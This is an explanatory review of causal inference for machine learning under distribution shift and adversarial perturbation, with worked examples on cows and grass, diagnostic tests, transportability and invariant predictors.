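# Causal inference applied to distribution shift and adversarial robustness in machine learning

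## What are causal models, distribution shifts and adversarial examples?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as what happens to patients if doctors prescribe a drug, or to sales if an airline raises its prices. Machine learning mostly deals with prediction. An image classifier, for example, is a function with millions of adjustable numbers that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "cow". Engineers set the numbers by fitting the function to a large collection of photographs with known labels. The usual justification for trusting the classifier assumes that future photographs will come from the same distribution as the collection.

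Two kinds of failure occur when that assumption breaks. The first happens when a system is used in different circumstances. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease whose accuracy depended on socio-economic conditions in Thai clinics. The second happens when someone alters an image too slightly for anyone to notice, making a classifier confuse one traffic sign with another. One line of research describes both failures with causal models, which go back to the path diagrams of the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s.

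### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation gives its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes and a noise term:

X_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i), for i = 1, …, n.

PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i (its parents), and the noise term U_i stands for everything else that influences it. The noise terms are independent of one another, since dependence between two of them would mean that the model is missing a common cause. Each equation is called a mechanism, and so is the distribution P(x_i | pa_i) that the equation and its noise produce together. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph, which has no loops in the models discussed here.

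The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The knob, the gas level, the flame and the state of the meat each run from 0 to 3, and the other variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no:

gas level = gas connected × knob

flame = gas level × igniter

meat cooked = flame × meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. This toy model has no noise, but a more realistic version would add a term for something like the wind or an igniter that sometimes fails.

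Much of the reasoning about such graphs relies on three ways of connecting three variables. In a chain, A → M → B, the middle variable is a mediator. The knob changes the flame through the gas level, so a cook who knows the gas level learns nothing more about the flame from the knob. In a fork, A ← C → B, the middle variable is a common cause, or confounder, which makes A and B correlate even if neither affects the other. That correlation disappears among cases with the same value of C. In a collider, A → C ← B, the middle variable is a shared effect, and knowing C creates a correlation between A and B. Gas level and igniter are independent in the grill, but a cook who has pressed the igniter and sees no flame can conclude that there is no gas.

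Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) state the general rule in *Causal Inference*. A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no effects in the set. If the set blocks every path between A and B, then A and B are independent given the set.

A chain, in which A affects B through M, and a fork, in which M affects both A and B, imply the same independences, so we can't distinguish them from those independences alone. Schölkopf and colleagues make a related point with stork populations and human birth rates, which correlate across Europe. The correlation is consistent with storks bringing babies, babies attracting storks, or economic development driving both. A causal model therefore contains more information than a distribution, and the extra information has to come from experiments, data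 gathered under varying conditions, or assumptions.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention is a change to one or more mechanisms. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with a constant. For example, if someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame is low regardless of the knob setting, the equation for the flame becomes flame = 1 and the meat comes out rare. The gas level is still 3, because changing an effect does not change its causes. After a soft intervention, X still depends on its causes, but through a different function or with different noise. For example, a worn valve might let through only half the gas.

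In terms of probability, the joint distribution of all the variables is the product of the mechanisms:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = Π_i P(x_i | pa_i).

A hard intervention on one variable removes that variable's factor from the product, a soft one replaces it, and the other factors stay the same. That the other factors stay the same is an assumption about the world, and it can be false. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that also change how a patient behaves, in which case the intervention changes the equation for the outcome too.

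Conditioning on a variable and intervening on it can give very different answers. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an espresso machine. The gauge on the boiler predicts the pressure inside very well, but breaking the gauge and forcing it to zero doesn't change the pressure, so P(pressure | do(gauge = 0)) = P(pressure).

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular case had some variable been different. Calculating it takes three steps: inferring the noise from what actually happened, changing the equation, and recomputing with the inferred noise. Wang and colleagues use a bet to show how this differs from an ordinary intervention. A player who will receive 10,000 dollars for correctly predicting a fair coin flip guesses heads and loses. Before the flip, either guess was worth 5,000 dollars on average, so the effect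 of intervening on the guess is zero. After the flip, the losing guess of heads means that the coin, which is the noise here, fell tails. If the guess is changed to tails and the result is recomputed with the same coin, the player wins 10,000 dollars.

Inferring the noise is usually the hard part. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* describes it as an inverse problem, in which the model has to be run backwards from the observed variables to the noise, after which the noise terms are no longer independent. A deeper difficulty is that different equations can give the same predictions for every observation and every intervention but different predictions for counterfactuals. Even a randomised trial will not always distinguish between them, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the drug.

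### Cows, grass and backdoor adjustment

In a hypothetical collection of photographs, half are from farms. Grass appears in 90% of the farm pictures and 10% of the others. Cows appear in 80% of the farm pictures and 20% of the others, whether or not there is grass. The causal graph is a fork, grass ← setting → cow.

Of every 100 photographs, 50 contain grass: 45 from farms and 5 from elsewhere. A picture with grass therefore has a 90% chance of being a farm picture, and

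P(cow | grass) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

For pictures without grass the same sum gives 0.26. Now suppose that somebody lays turf in front of the camera before every shot, on farms and elsewhere alike. All the pictures contain grass, half of them still come from farms, and

P(cow | do(grass)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

That is just the share of cows in the whole collection. Turf does not bring cows.

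The second sum is a backdoor adjustment, which averages over an observed confounder Z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The ordinary conditional probability has the same form with P(z | x) in place of P(z), which is why its weights were 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. The calculation doesn't require an experiment that changes the grass, as long as Z meets the backdoor criterion. This means that Z contains no direct or indirect effect of X and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. The data must also contain every value of X at every value of Z. If all the farm pictures had grass, nobody could use them to estimate how often cows appear on a farm without it.

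A classifier that answers "cow" whenever a picture contains grass is right on 74% of the collection. It will also be right on about 74% of any test set held back from the same collection, and that score doesn't show that the rule has no bearing on cows. If someone laid or removed turf at random, accuracy would drop to 50%. In a country where grass grew on 10% of farms and 90% of other places, it would be 26%, well below guessing. Kaddour and colleagues reproduce a real case, in which a commercial image tagger recognised cows on an alpine pasture but missed them on a beach. They insist that such reliance is not a malfunction. Grass does carry information about cows within the training data, and a procedure that rewards only accuracy on those data does nothing to discourage its use.

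Backdoor adjustment requires data on the confounder, which are often unavailable. Front-door adjustment instead uses a mediator M that carries the whole effect of X on Y and that the hidden confounder does not directly affect. It combines the effect of X on M with the effect of M on Y: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′). Judea Pearl gave three conditions under which this works. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (Wu and Robeva, 2026) shows that the only indispensable one is that the mediators intercept every directed path from X to Y.

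An instrumental variable affects the outcome only through X and is independent of the confounder. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) gives the price of fuel as an example. Holidays raise both air fares and demand, but fuel costs affect fares independently of holidays, so changes in sales that follow changes in fuel costs show the effect of the fare itself. According to the survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), some robustness researchers use random or adversarial disturbances of the input as instruments.

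### Ordinary training and the types of shift

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given n examples (x_i, y_i), a family H of candidate functions and a loss that measures the size of an error, it selects

ĝ = argmin over g in H of (1/n) Σ_i loss(y_i, g(x_i)).

ERM pools the training examples and ignores which environment each came from. An environment is a source of data, such as a hospital, a state or a year, with its own distribution P^e(X, Y). Users care about the expected loss in the environment where they apply the model, and a low average loss on the pooled training data guarantees little about that unless the new environment's distribution resembles the training distribution.

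Here p is the training distribution and q is the distribution in use. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), a distribution shift from p to q can change one factor without changing the other. The common names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | q(x) ≠ p(x) | q(y \| x) = p(y \| x) |
| Label shift | q(y) ≠ p(y) | q(x \| y) = p(x \| y) |
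| Concept shift | q(y \| x) ≠ p(y \| x) | nothing in particular |

Usage varies. For example, *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls label shift "prior probability shift" and uses "concept shift" only when q(x) = p(x) also holds.

Under the broader definition, the types overlap. Suppose cows now appear in only one photograph in ten, while grass still appears in 74% of photographs with cows and 26% of photographs without them. This is a label shift, but it also changes p(y | x). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a cow given grass falls from 0.74 to 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.234), or about 0.24. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) places covariate and label shift in a single family, in which the ratio of the new density to the old is a product h(x) g(y). The shift is a covariate shift when g = 1 and a label shift when h = 1, and every other member amounts to one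 followed by the other.

The name of a shift also depends on what the classifier takes as input. Suppose the share of farm pictures falls from a half to a tenth and nothing else changes. For a classifier whose input includes the setting, this is a covariate shift, since cows are as common on farms as before. For a classifier that sees only whether there is grass, P(cow | grass) falls from 0.74 to 0.5, so the same change is a concept shift. If turf is instead added at random to half the pictures, the share of pictures with grass and the share with cows both stay at 50%, but P(cow | grass) again falls to 0.5. This is a concept shift even in the narrow sense, although nothing about cows or farms has changed. These names describe how the distribution of inputs and labels has changed, but they don't identify which part of the process behind it changed.

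Concept shift is also hard to measure, because comparing p(y | x) with q(y | x) at the same input x is meaningless where x can occur in only one of the two distributions. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) instead pairs inputs from the two distributions using optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move one distribution onto the other, and averages the difference in labels over the pairs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) bases its definition on the same kind of pairing.

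### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model errs while the true label stays the same. Given a model g and an input x with label y, the attacker looks for

x′ = argmax of loss(y, g(x′)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε.

The permitted inputs form a ball of radius ε around x, whose shape depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm limits how far each pixel value may move, and the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean distance from x. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can compute how the loss changes with each pixel, take a small step that raises the loss, return to the ball if the step has left it, and repeat.

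Changes too small to see may have a large effect when they add up across many pixels. Suppose a model scores an image with a weighted sum of its pixel values. The worst ℓ∞ attack of size ε moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the score by ε Σ|w_i|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale, the score moves by 5.9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by about 0.015. Deep networks are not weighted sums, so this is only a rough guide to them, but it explains why resistance to random noise is such weak evidence of resistance to attack.

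Schölkopf and colleagues regard the norm ball as a crude approximation to human robustness. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can move it far outside the ball, though no viewer would notice. The ball is useful because it makes the problem precise.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. It puts the attacker's problem inside the training problem:

minimise over g: (1/n) Σ_i max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of loss(y_i, g(x_i + δ)).

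In each round, the procedure attacks the current model on a batch of training images, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images with their original labels. The next round runs new attacks against the adjusted model. The attacks add to the computation needed for training, because each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

Distribution shift leads to a similar formula. Schölkopf and colleagues propose minimising the largest expected loss over a set of distributions that interventions on a causal model could produce, rather than the average loss on the training data. This gives a predictor for shifting environments if the set contains natural interventions, such as a change of location or measuring conditions, and adversarial training if it contains the changes an attacker could make.

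The shared formula rests on a proposal that both failures change some of the mechanisms that produce the data and leave others fixed. Schölkopf and colleagues hold that any change in a real distribution comes from a change in at least one mechanism, and they hypothesise that small changes usually leave most mechanisms alone. The photographs fit this description. Turf changes the mechanism for grass, and a new share of farm pictures changes the mechanism for setting, but in both cases cows still appear in 80% of farm pictures and 20% of the others. A classifier that used the setting would therefore be right 80% of the time before and after either change. The grass rule happens to stay 74% accurate when the share of farm pictures changes, but its accuracy falls when turf is introduced.

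An adversarial attack fits this causal picture less neatly. The attacker replaces the step that turns a scene into pixel values but leaves the animal in the scene unchanged, so the label stays the same. However, the attacker chooses δ using the gradients of the model under attack, whereas a change of hospital or season does not depend on the model. The causal approach also requires knowing the mechanisms. Kaddour and colleagues warn that claims about such interventions are only as good as the causal model behind them, and that its assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounders, are difficult to verify. In the example, the setting was given as a labelled variable, whereas a real classifier has to work from the pixels.

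## How does a causal graph describe a distribution shift?

Weather stations at higher altitudes record lower temperatures. In their 2021 review, Schölkopf and colleagues imagine two sets of stations, one in Austria and one in Switzerland. The joint distribution of altitude A and temperature T differs between the two countries because their stations stand at different heights. The physics that makes mountain air cold is the same in both, so P(T | A) should be nearly the same too. There are two ways to factor the joint distribution:

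P(a, t) = P(a) P(t | a) = P(t) P(a | t).

The first factorization follows the causal arrow A → T, and only P(a) differs between the countries. In the second, both factors differ, because the likely altitude of a station with a given temperature depends on how many high stations the country has.

### Independent mechanisms

The first factorisation is useful because of an assumption that the review calls the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It holds that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. The variables themselves can still be correlated. Altitude and temperature are strongly correlated, for example, but a list of Swiss altitudes does not show how temperature falls with height. Schölkopf and colleagues make "no information" precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints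 a given description. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing their descriptions together saves no space compared with compressing them separately. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so the definition does not provide a general test for independence.

The review presents the hypothesis that small shifts alter few mechanisms as a consequence of this principle, but the hypothesis also needs an assumption about how the world changes. Mechanisms that can change separately may still change together, for example when a hospital moves to a new district and buys new scanners at the same time. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) believe that most shifts in healthcare are joint shifts, in which several components of P(X, Y) change at once. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because a change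 in one mechanism, such as the distribution of a hidden confounder, can change P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X) together.

If the hypothesis holds, a model built from separate mechanisms should adapt quickly, since most of its parts need no retraining. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) tested this on synthetic data with 10 or 20 variables. Every model had one small neural network per variable. In the causal models, each network received only its variable's direct causes, while in the other models it received all the other variables. The causal models adapted fastest to new interventions, and their advantage was greatest when data were scarce and the graph had few arrows. Each intervention changed only one variable's mechanism, so the results show how much causal models help when the hypothesis holds, but they are no evidence that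 it holds for real shifts.

### Which conditional distributions survive

To describe a shift, one adds a node S to the graph to represent the environment and draws an arrow from S to every variable whose mechanism may differ between environments. By the usual blocking rule for paths, if a set Z blocks every path between S and Y, then P(y | z) is the same in every environment. With one input X and a label Y, three simple cases cover many of the possible shifts.

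| Graph | Example of the shift | P(Y \| X) | P(X \| Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → X → Y | older patients, where age X raises the risk of disease Y | survives | generally changes |
| S → Y → X | a more common disease Y, with symptom X | generally changes | survives |
| Y → X ← S | a new scanner, which records disease Y differently in image X | generally changes | generally changes |

In the scanner case, X is a collider, so conditioning on the image connects the environment to the disease. P(Y) stays the same across environments, but it is of little use for diagnosis.

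Real diagnostic problems have more variables, and the graph can show whether adding one as an input will help. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) studies the diagnosis of heart conditions from electrocardiograms. Age V affects both the condition Y and the recording X, and the new population is older, so the graph is S → V → Y, with V → X and Y → X. Conditioning on the recording alone leaves the path from S through age to the condition open. Conditioning on age as well blocks that path, so P(Y | X, V) stays the same in the new population, while P(Y | X) generally changes. In one simulation, the relationship between the signal and the condition reversed between two groups of patients, and a model without the group variable did worse than chance when more than 80% of the new population belonged to one group.

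Blaas and colleagues used 21,837 real recordings and raised the share of patients over 74 in the test set from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age to the model's input improved performance only marginally, and not for every condition. They suggest that the conditions affect the recordings much more strongly than age affects the conditions. The graph shows that P(Y | X) can change but doesn't give the size of the change.

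Adding a variable V can also do harm. If a hidden common cause links V to Y, and the shift changes how V depends on that cause, then V is a collider between S and the cause. Conditioning on V opens a previously closed path between S and Y. In simulations of this kind of shift, neither model was robust, and a method that removed information about V did slightly better.

Rulers in skin images can mislead a classifier, just as grass can in photographs of cows. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an image depends on both core factors, such as the shape of a lesion, and non-core factors, such as a ruler beside it, while the label depends only on the core factors. P(Y | X), the probability of a label given an image, then differs between a clinic that places rulers mainly beside malignant lesions and one that uses them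 for every patient. Butler and colleagues draw a similar graph for the ink marks that dermatologists leave on suspicious skin. An arrow from the clinic to the marks shows that they are the unstable part of the image, even before data from a second clinic are available.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes prediction problems by the direction of the arrow between the input X and the label Y. Predicting how a cell will splice a gene from its DNA sequence is causal prediction, since the sequence affects the splicing. Recognising a handwritten digit is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. In causal prediction, P(Y | X) is the mechanism, and there is no reason for it to change when P(X) does. In anticausal prediction, P(X | Y) is the mechanism, and P(Y | X) depends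 on how common each label is.

A medical test is a simple anticausal example. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases of a disease and gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 10% have the disease, 90 of the 100 ill patients test positive and so do 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so P(disease | positive) = 0.5. Among 1,000 patients at another clinic where half have the disease, 450 of the 500 ill patients test positive and so do 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so P(disease | positive) = 0.9.

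The test is the same at both clinics, so only the prevalence differs in the causal factorisation P(disease) P(result | disease). In the other factorisation, P(result) P(disease | result), both factors differ. The share of positive results rises from 18% to 50%, the probability of disease after a positive result rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability after a negative result rises from about 0.01 to 0.1. A model trained at the first clinic to estimate P(disease | result) would therefore be badly calibrated at the second.

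Correcting it does not require retraining. If P′(y) is the new prevalence, Bayes' rule gives

P′(y | x) = P(x | y) P′(y) / Σ_y′ P(x | y′) P′(y′).

Even the prevalence can be estimated from unlabelled data. If a test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a share π of patients are ill, the share of positive results is r = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (r − 0.1) / 0.8. If half the results are positive, π is 0.5. This works for any test that is positive at different rates in ill and healthy people. With more than two possible labels, Schölkopf and colleagues require that no two label distributions produce the same distribution of inputs.

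The correction also depends on knowing that the prevalence has changed and the test has not. Suppose the prevalence at the second clinic is still 10%, but a faulty batch of tests gives false positives for about 46% of healthy people. Of 1,000 patients, 500 again test positive, but only 90 of them are ill, so P(disease | positive) is 0.18. The correction would still give 0.9, because the unlabelled results are the same as when the prevalence changes. The 2012 paper sketches ways to tell such cases apart when the inputs are continuous, but they rely on assumptions about the shape of the noise.

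Butler and colleagues illustrate the same mistake with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators reweight the training data to match the new inputs, which helps little. The hospitals use different monitors, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

Causal prediction avoids this problem, but finite data creates a practical one. A learning procedure tends to select simple functions that fit well where it has many examples. If it learns from patients aged 20 to 40, it may fit a straight line to a relation that bends at 60. Its estimate of P(Y | X) is then poor for older patients, even though the shift in age leaves P(Y | X) unchanged.

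The direction of the arrow is not always obvious, because it depends on what the label records. A tumour affects how tissue looks under a microscope, which suggests that predicting the tumour from the image is anticausal. But if the label is a pathologist's judgement of the image, the image causes the label.

### Unlabelled data as a test of the theory

The distinction also implies when semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a labelled training set, should help. More inputs give a better estimate of P(X). In causal prediction, P(X) carries no information about the mechanism P(Y | X), so the additional inputs should not help. In anticausal prediction, P(X) is a mixture of the distributions P(X | Y) for the different labels. If images of 1s and 7s form two clusters, unlabelled images help to locate the boundary between them.

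Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against other researchers' published experiments. For regression, they sorted 31 datasets by causal direction before the analysis. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets they judged anticausal (p = 0.0156), but made little difference on the nine they judged causal (p = 0.6523). The causal direction of the remaining datasets was unclear. Two collections of classification datasets showed a similar pattern, but they included only four causal datasets in total.

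This evidence is suggestive but limited. The paper acknowledges that the sorting was subjective, and 0.0156 is the smallest p-value that a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven datasets. A non-significant result on nine datasets does not show that there is no effect, and the paper includes no direct test of the difference between the two groups. A later review, *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), reports similar results in language processing.

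### When a result carries over to another population

Treatment effects, like predictions, may change when the population changes. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) ask when an effect measured in a randomised trial in one population also holds in another where only observational data exist. They call this transportability. Their selection diagrams are causal graphs with a square node S pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. A variable without such a node is assumed to have the same mechanism in both.

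In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. The only selection node points to age, Z. Within each age group the effect is therefore the same in both cities, and

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

where the asterisk marks New York. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger people and 30 in older people. If 30% of people in Los Angeles are older, the average effect there is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points. If 60% are older in New York, it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 points. The trial's result carries over after reweighting.

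The same formula fails if Z is language proficiency. Proficiency affects neither treatment nor recovery but depends on age, which nobody has recorded. Suppose 80% of proficient speakers in Los Angeles are older, so the effect among them is 26 points. New Yorkers become proficient sooner, and only half of their proficient speakers are older, so the effect among them is 20 points. The effect at a given level of proficiency therefore does not carry over from Los Angeles to New York. The overall effect carries over without reweighting if the cities have the same age distribution, but not if the difference in proficiency reflects a difference in age. Data on treatment, proficiency and recovery can't distinguish these two situations, so choosing the right formula requires knowing how the cities differ.

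Some diagrams permit no formula. If a selection node points to the outcome, the trial does not show how New Yorkers respond. Observational data from New York are then enough to estimate the effect if nothing confounds treatment and outcome. If there is a hidden confounder, estimating the effect requires another experiment or stronger assumptions. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that takes a selection diagram and either returns a formula or establishes that none exists.

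### Dividing a loss of accuracy among mechanisms

When a model does worse in a new environment, its developers want to know which change is responsible. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) replace the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and record how much a chosen quantity changes at each step. They explicitly exclude adversarial perturbations, which can change the joint distribution arbitrarily. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to a model's performance.

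The order of replacement matters. Suppose doctors classify everyone who tests positive as ill. At the first clinic, where 10% of patients are ill, this rule is right for 90% of patients. At a third clinic, half the patients are ill, and the test detects only 70% of cases but still gives false positives for 10% of healthy people. Accuracy there is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 80%.

If the prevalence changes first, accuracy stays at 90%, and the worse test then costs all 10 points. If the test changes first, accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 88%, and the new prevalence costs the other 8 points. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages over all the orders. It assigns (0 + 8) / 2 = 4 points to prevalence and (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 to the test. In general, mechanism i out of n receives

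φ_i = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)],

where T runs over all sets of mechanisms that do not include i, and v(T) is the change in performance when only the mechanisms in T are new. The shares add up to the total change. A share can be negative, since some shifts make a model's task easier.

Nobody has data from a clinic with the new patients and the old test, so Zhang and colleagues estimate v(T) by reweighting the original data. They train classifiers to tell the two environments apart and use the classifiers' probabilities to calculate how much more or less common each case would be if the mechanisms in T were new. This fails for cases that never occur in the original data. The number of sets T also doubles with each additional mechanism. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes an alternative that needs less computation because it follows a single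 causal order, but ignores how the shares depend on that order.

In their main medical example, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths among intensive-care patients in the American Midwest and tested it in the South. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the age distribution. Adding older patients to the training data then reduced the performance loss by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the few available Southern records. The researchers had created much of the age difference by removing older patients from the Midwestern data. The result therefore confirms that the method can find a known shift, but the researchers had no such check on the shares it attributed to other mechanisms.

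In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) apply the method to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using data from 53 patients, four centres and seven annotators. When they trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it on another's, differences in annotation contributed an average of 7.4% to the drop in overlap with the expert outline, and differences in scanning contributed 1.6%. When they tested it at a new centre, scanning contributed 6.5% and annotation 2.6%. The ranking is plausible, but the standard deviations ranged from 5.8% to 9.1%, and each was larger than the corresponding average.

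A coarser division can also be informative. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) first separates covariate shift from changes in the outcome given the inputs, and then looks for the variables responsible. A model of hospital readmission fell from 70% to 53% accuracy when applied to heart-failure patients, mainly because of covariate shift. A model of health insurance coverage had 84% accuracy in Nebraska but 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the relationship between inputs and outcomes differed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for the patients whom a shift affects most. In a comparison between hospitals, it found a subgroup, making up 41.8% of the new data, for which accuracy had dropped by 15.4%. The investigators then found that the hospitals had extracted one feature, the number of encounters, differently, a problem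 that calls for a corrected database query rather than a more robust model.

### What has to be known in advance

All the attributions to mechanisms depend on the graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a linear model predicts Y from X and loses the same amount of accuracy in two cases. If X causes Y and the distribution of X has shifted, the loss is due entirely to X, but if Y causes X and the distribution of Y has shifted, it is due entirely to Y. When they gave their method a graph with the arrow reversed in a simulation, it attributed the loss to both mechanisms. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still starts from a "correctly assumed causal graph".

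Given the graph, data from both environments can show which mechanisms differ. Budhathoki and colleagues pool the data, add a variable that records the environment, and test whether each original variable is independent of the environment given that variable's direct causes. If a variable is not independent, its mechanism has changed. The test requires measurements of all the direct causes and enough data to detect the difference.

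Before deployment there are no data from the new environment, so someone has to judge which mechanisms could change. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this demands more than drawing a causal graph for a single population. But the complete graph is not always necessary. Blaas and colleagues needed to know that age affects heart disease and that the risk at each age would stay the same, and they could check the second by counting cases. Butler and colleagues warn that real graphs are often wrong or incomplete, and that changes in professional norms or hospital workflow may not fit into a graph. Even the definition of the label can change. When doctors moved from the Sepsis-2 criteria to Sepsis-3, which rely on organ dysfunction instead of inflammation, a patient could gain or lose the diagnosis without their health changing.

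## When are predictions from causes robust, and what do they cost?

A predictor that relies on one stable mechanism keeps working when other mechanisms change, but it can't use the information those mechanisms provide. If the inputs include all the direct causes of Y, and interventions don't change the mechanism that generates Y, then the predictor based on those causes alone has the lowest worst-case error over all such interventions.

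Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a version of this theorem for squared error. Let S be the set of direct causes, and let 𝒫 contain every distribution in which P(Y | X_S) is the same as in training. Then the predictor f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S] achieves

min over f of sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − f(X))²].

The proof compares f_S with an arbitrary predictor f. For any distribution P in 𝒫, there is a distribution Q, also in 𝒫, in which the causes and Y have the same joint distribution as in P, but the remaining inputs are random noise independent of both. Those inputs don't help predict Y under Q, so f can do no better there than f_S, whose error is the same under Q as under P. The worst-case error of f over 𝒫 is therefore at least as large as that of f_S.

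### A worked example

Suppose that X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect:

X1 = N1

Y = X1 + N_Y

X2 = bY + N2

The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 could be a risk factor, Y the severity of a disease, and X2 a test result whose sensitivity b depends on a clinic's equipment. In training, b = 1.

Someone who knows X1 still lacks N_Y. In training, X2 − X1 equals N_Y + N2, so the best estimate of N_Y is half of X2 − X1, and the best predictor of Y is (X1 + X2)/2. At other values of b its mean squared error is

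[(1 − b)² + (2 − b)² + 1] / 4.

The causal predictor, X1, leaves out N_Y, so its error is 1 whatever b becomes. The table compares the two predictors' errors with that of a compromise predictor and with the lowest error achievable when the new b is known, 1/(1 + b²).

| b | (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.8 X1 + 0.4 X2 | X1 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
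| 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 2.48 | 1 | 0.5 |

In training, the causal predictor has twice the error of the ordinary predictor. The two have equal error when b² − 3b + 1 = 0, which is at about b = 0.38 and b = 2.62. Between those values the ordinary predictor has lower error, so using only causes helps only if the shift moves b outside that range.

When b = 0, which corresponds to the distribution Q in the proof, X2 is pure noise and no predictor has an error below 1. If b can't fall to 0, the proof no longer applies. For example, if b always stays between 0.5 and 1.5, the compromise predictor, 0.8 X1 + 0.4 X2, has the lowest worst-case error. Its error never exceeds 0.8 in that range, and no predictor has an error below 0.8 at b = 0.5.

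Users may also care less about the worst case than the average. If b varies between clinics with mean 1 and variance s², the ordinary predictor's average error is 0.5 + s²/2, so the causal predictor has a lower average error only if s² is greater than 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a similar model in which the ordinary predictor learns from several environments. If the coefficient corresponding to b has mean zero, the invariant predictor is always better on average. Otherwise, it is better only if the coefficient varies enough.

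### What the assumptions exclude

Y's mechanism has to stay the same in the new environment too. This assumption could fail if, for example, a new treatment made the disease milder at every level of X1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption on training data, but they believe that any non-trivial guarantee about an unseen environment requires one of this kind.

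Much of image recognition does not meet the requirement that the inputs include the direct causes, because it is usually anticausal, meaning that the label causes the pixels. A predictor restricted to causes of the label would have to ignore every pixel and always give the base rate. Image classifiers can still fail when a correlation in their training data changes. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) trained a network to recognise glasses on photographs in which people with glasses had lower image quality. Its error rate was 2% on similar photographs and 65% when they reversed the relation. To avoid this, a model has to learn stable features from the pixels.

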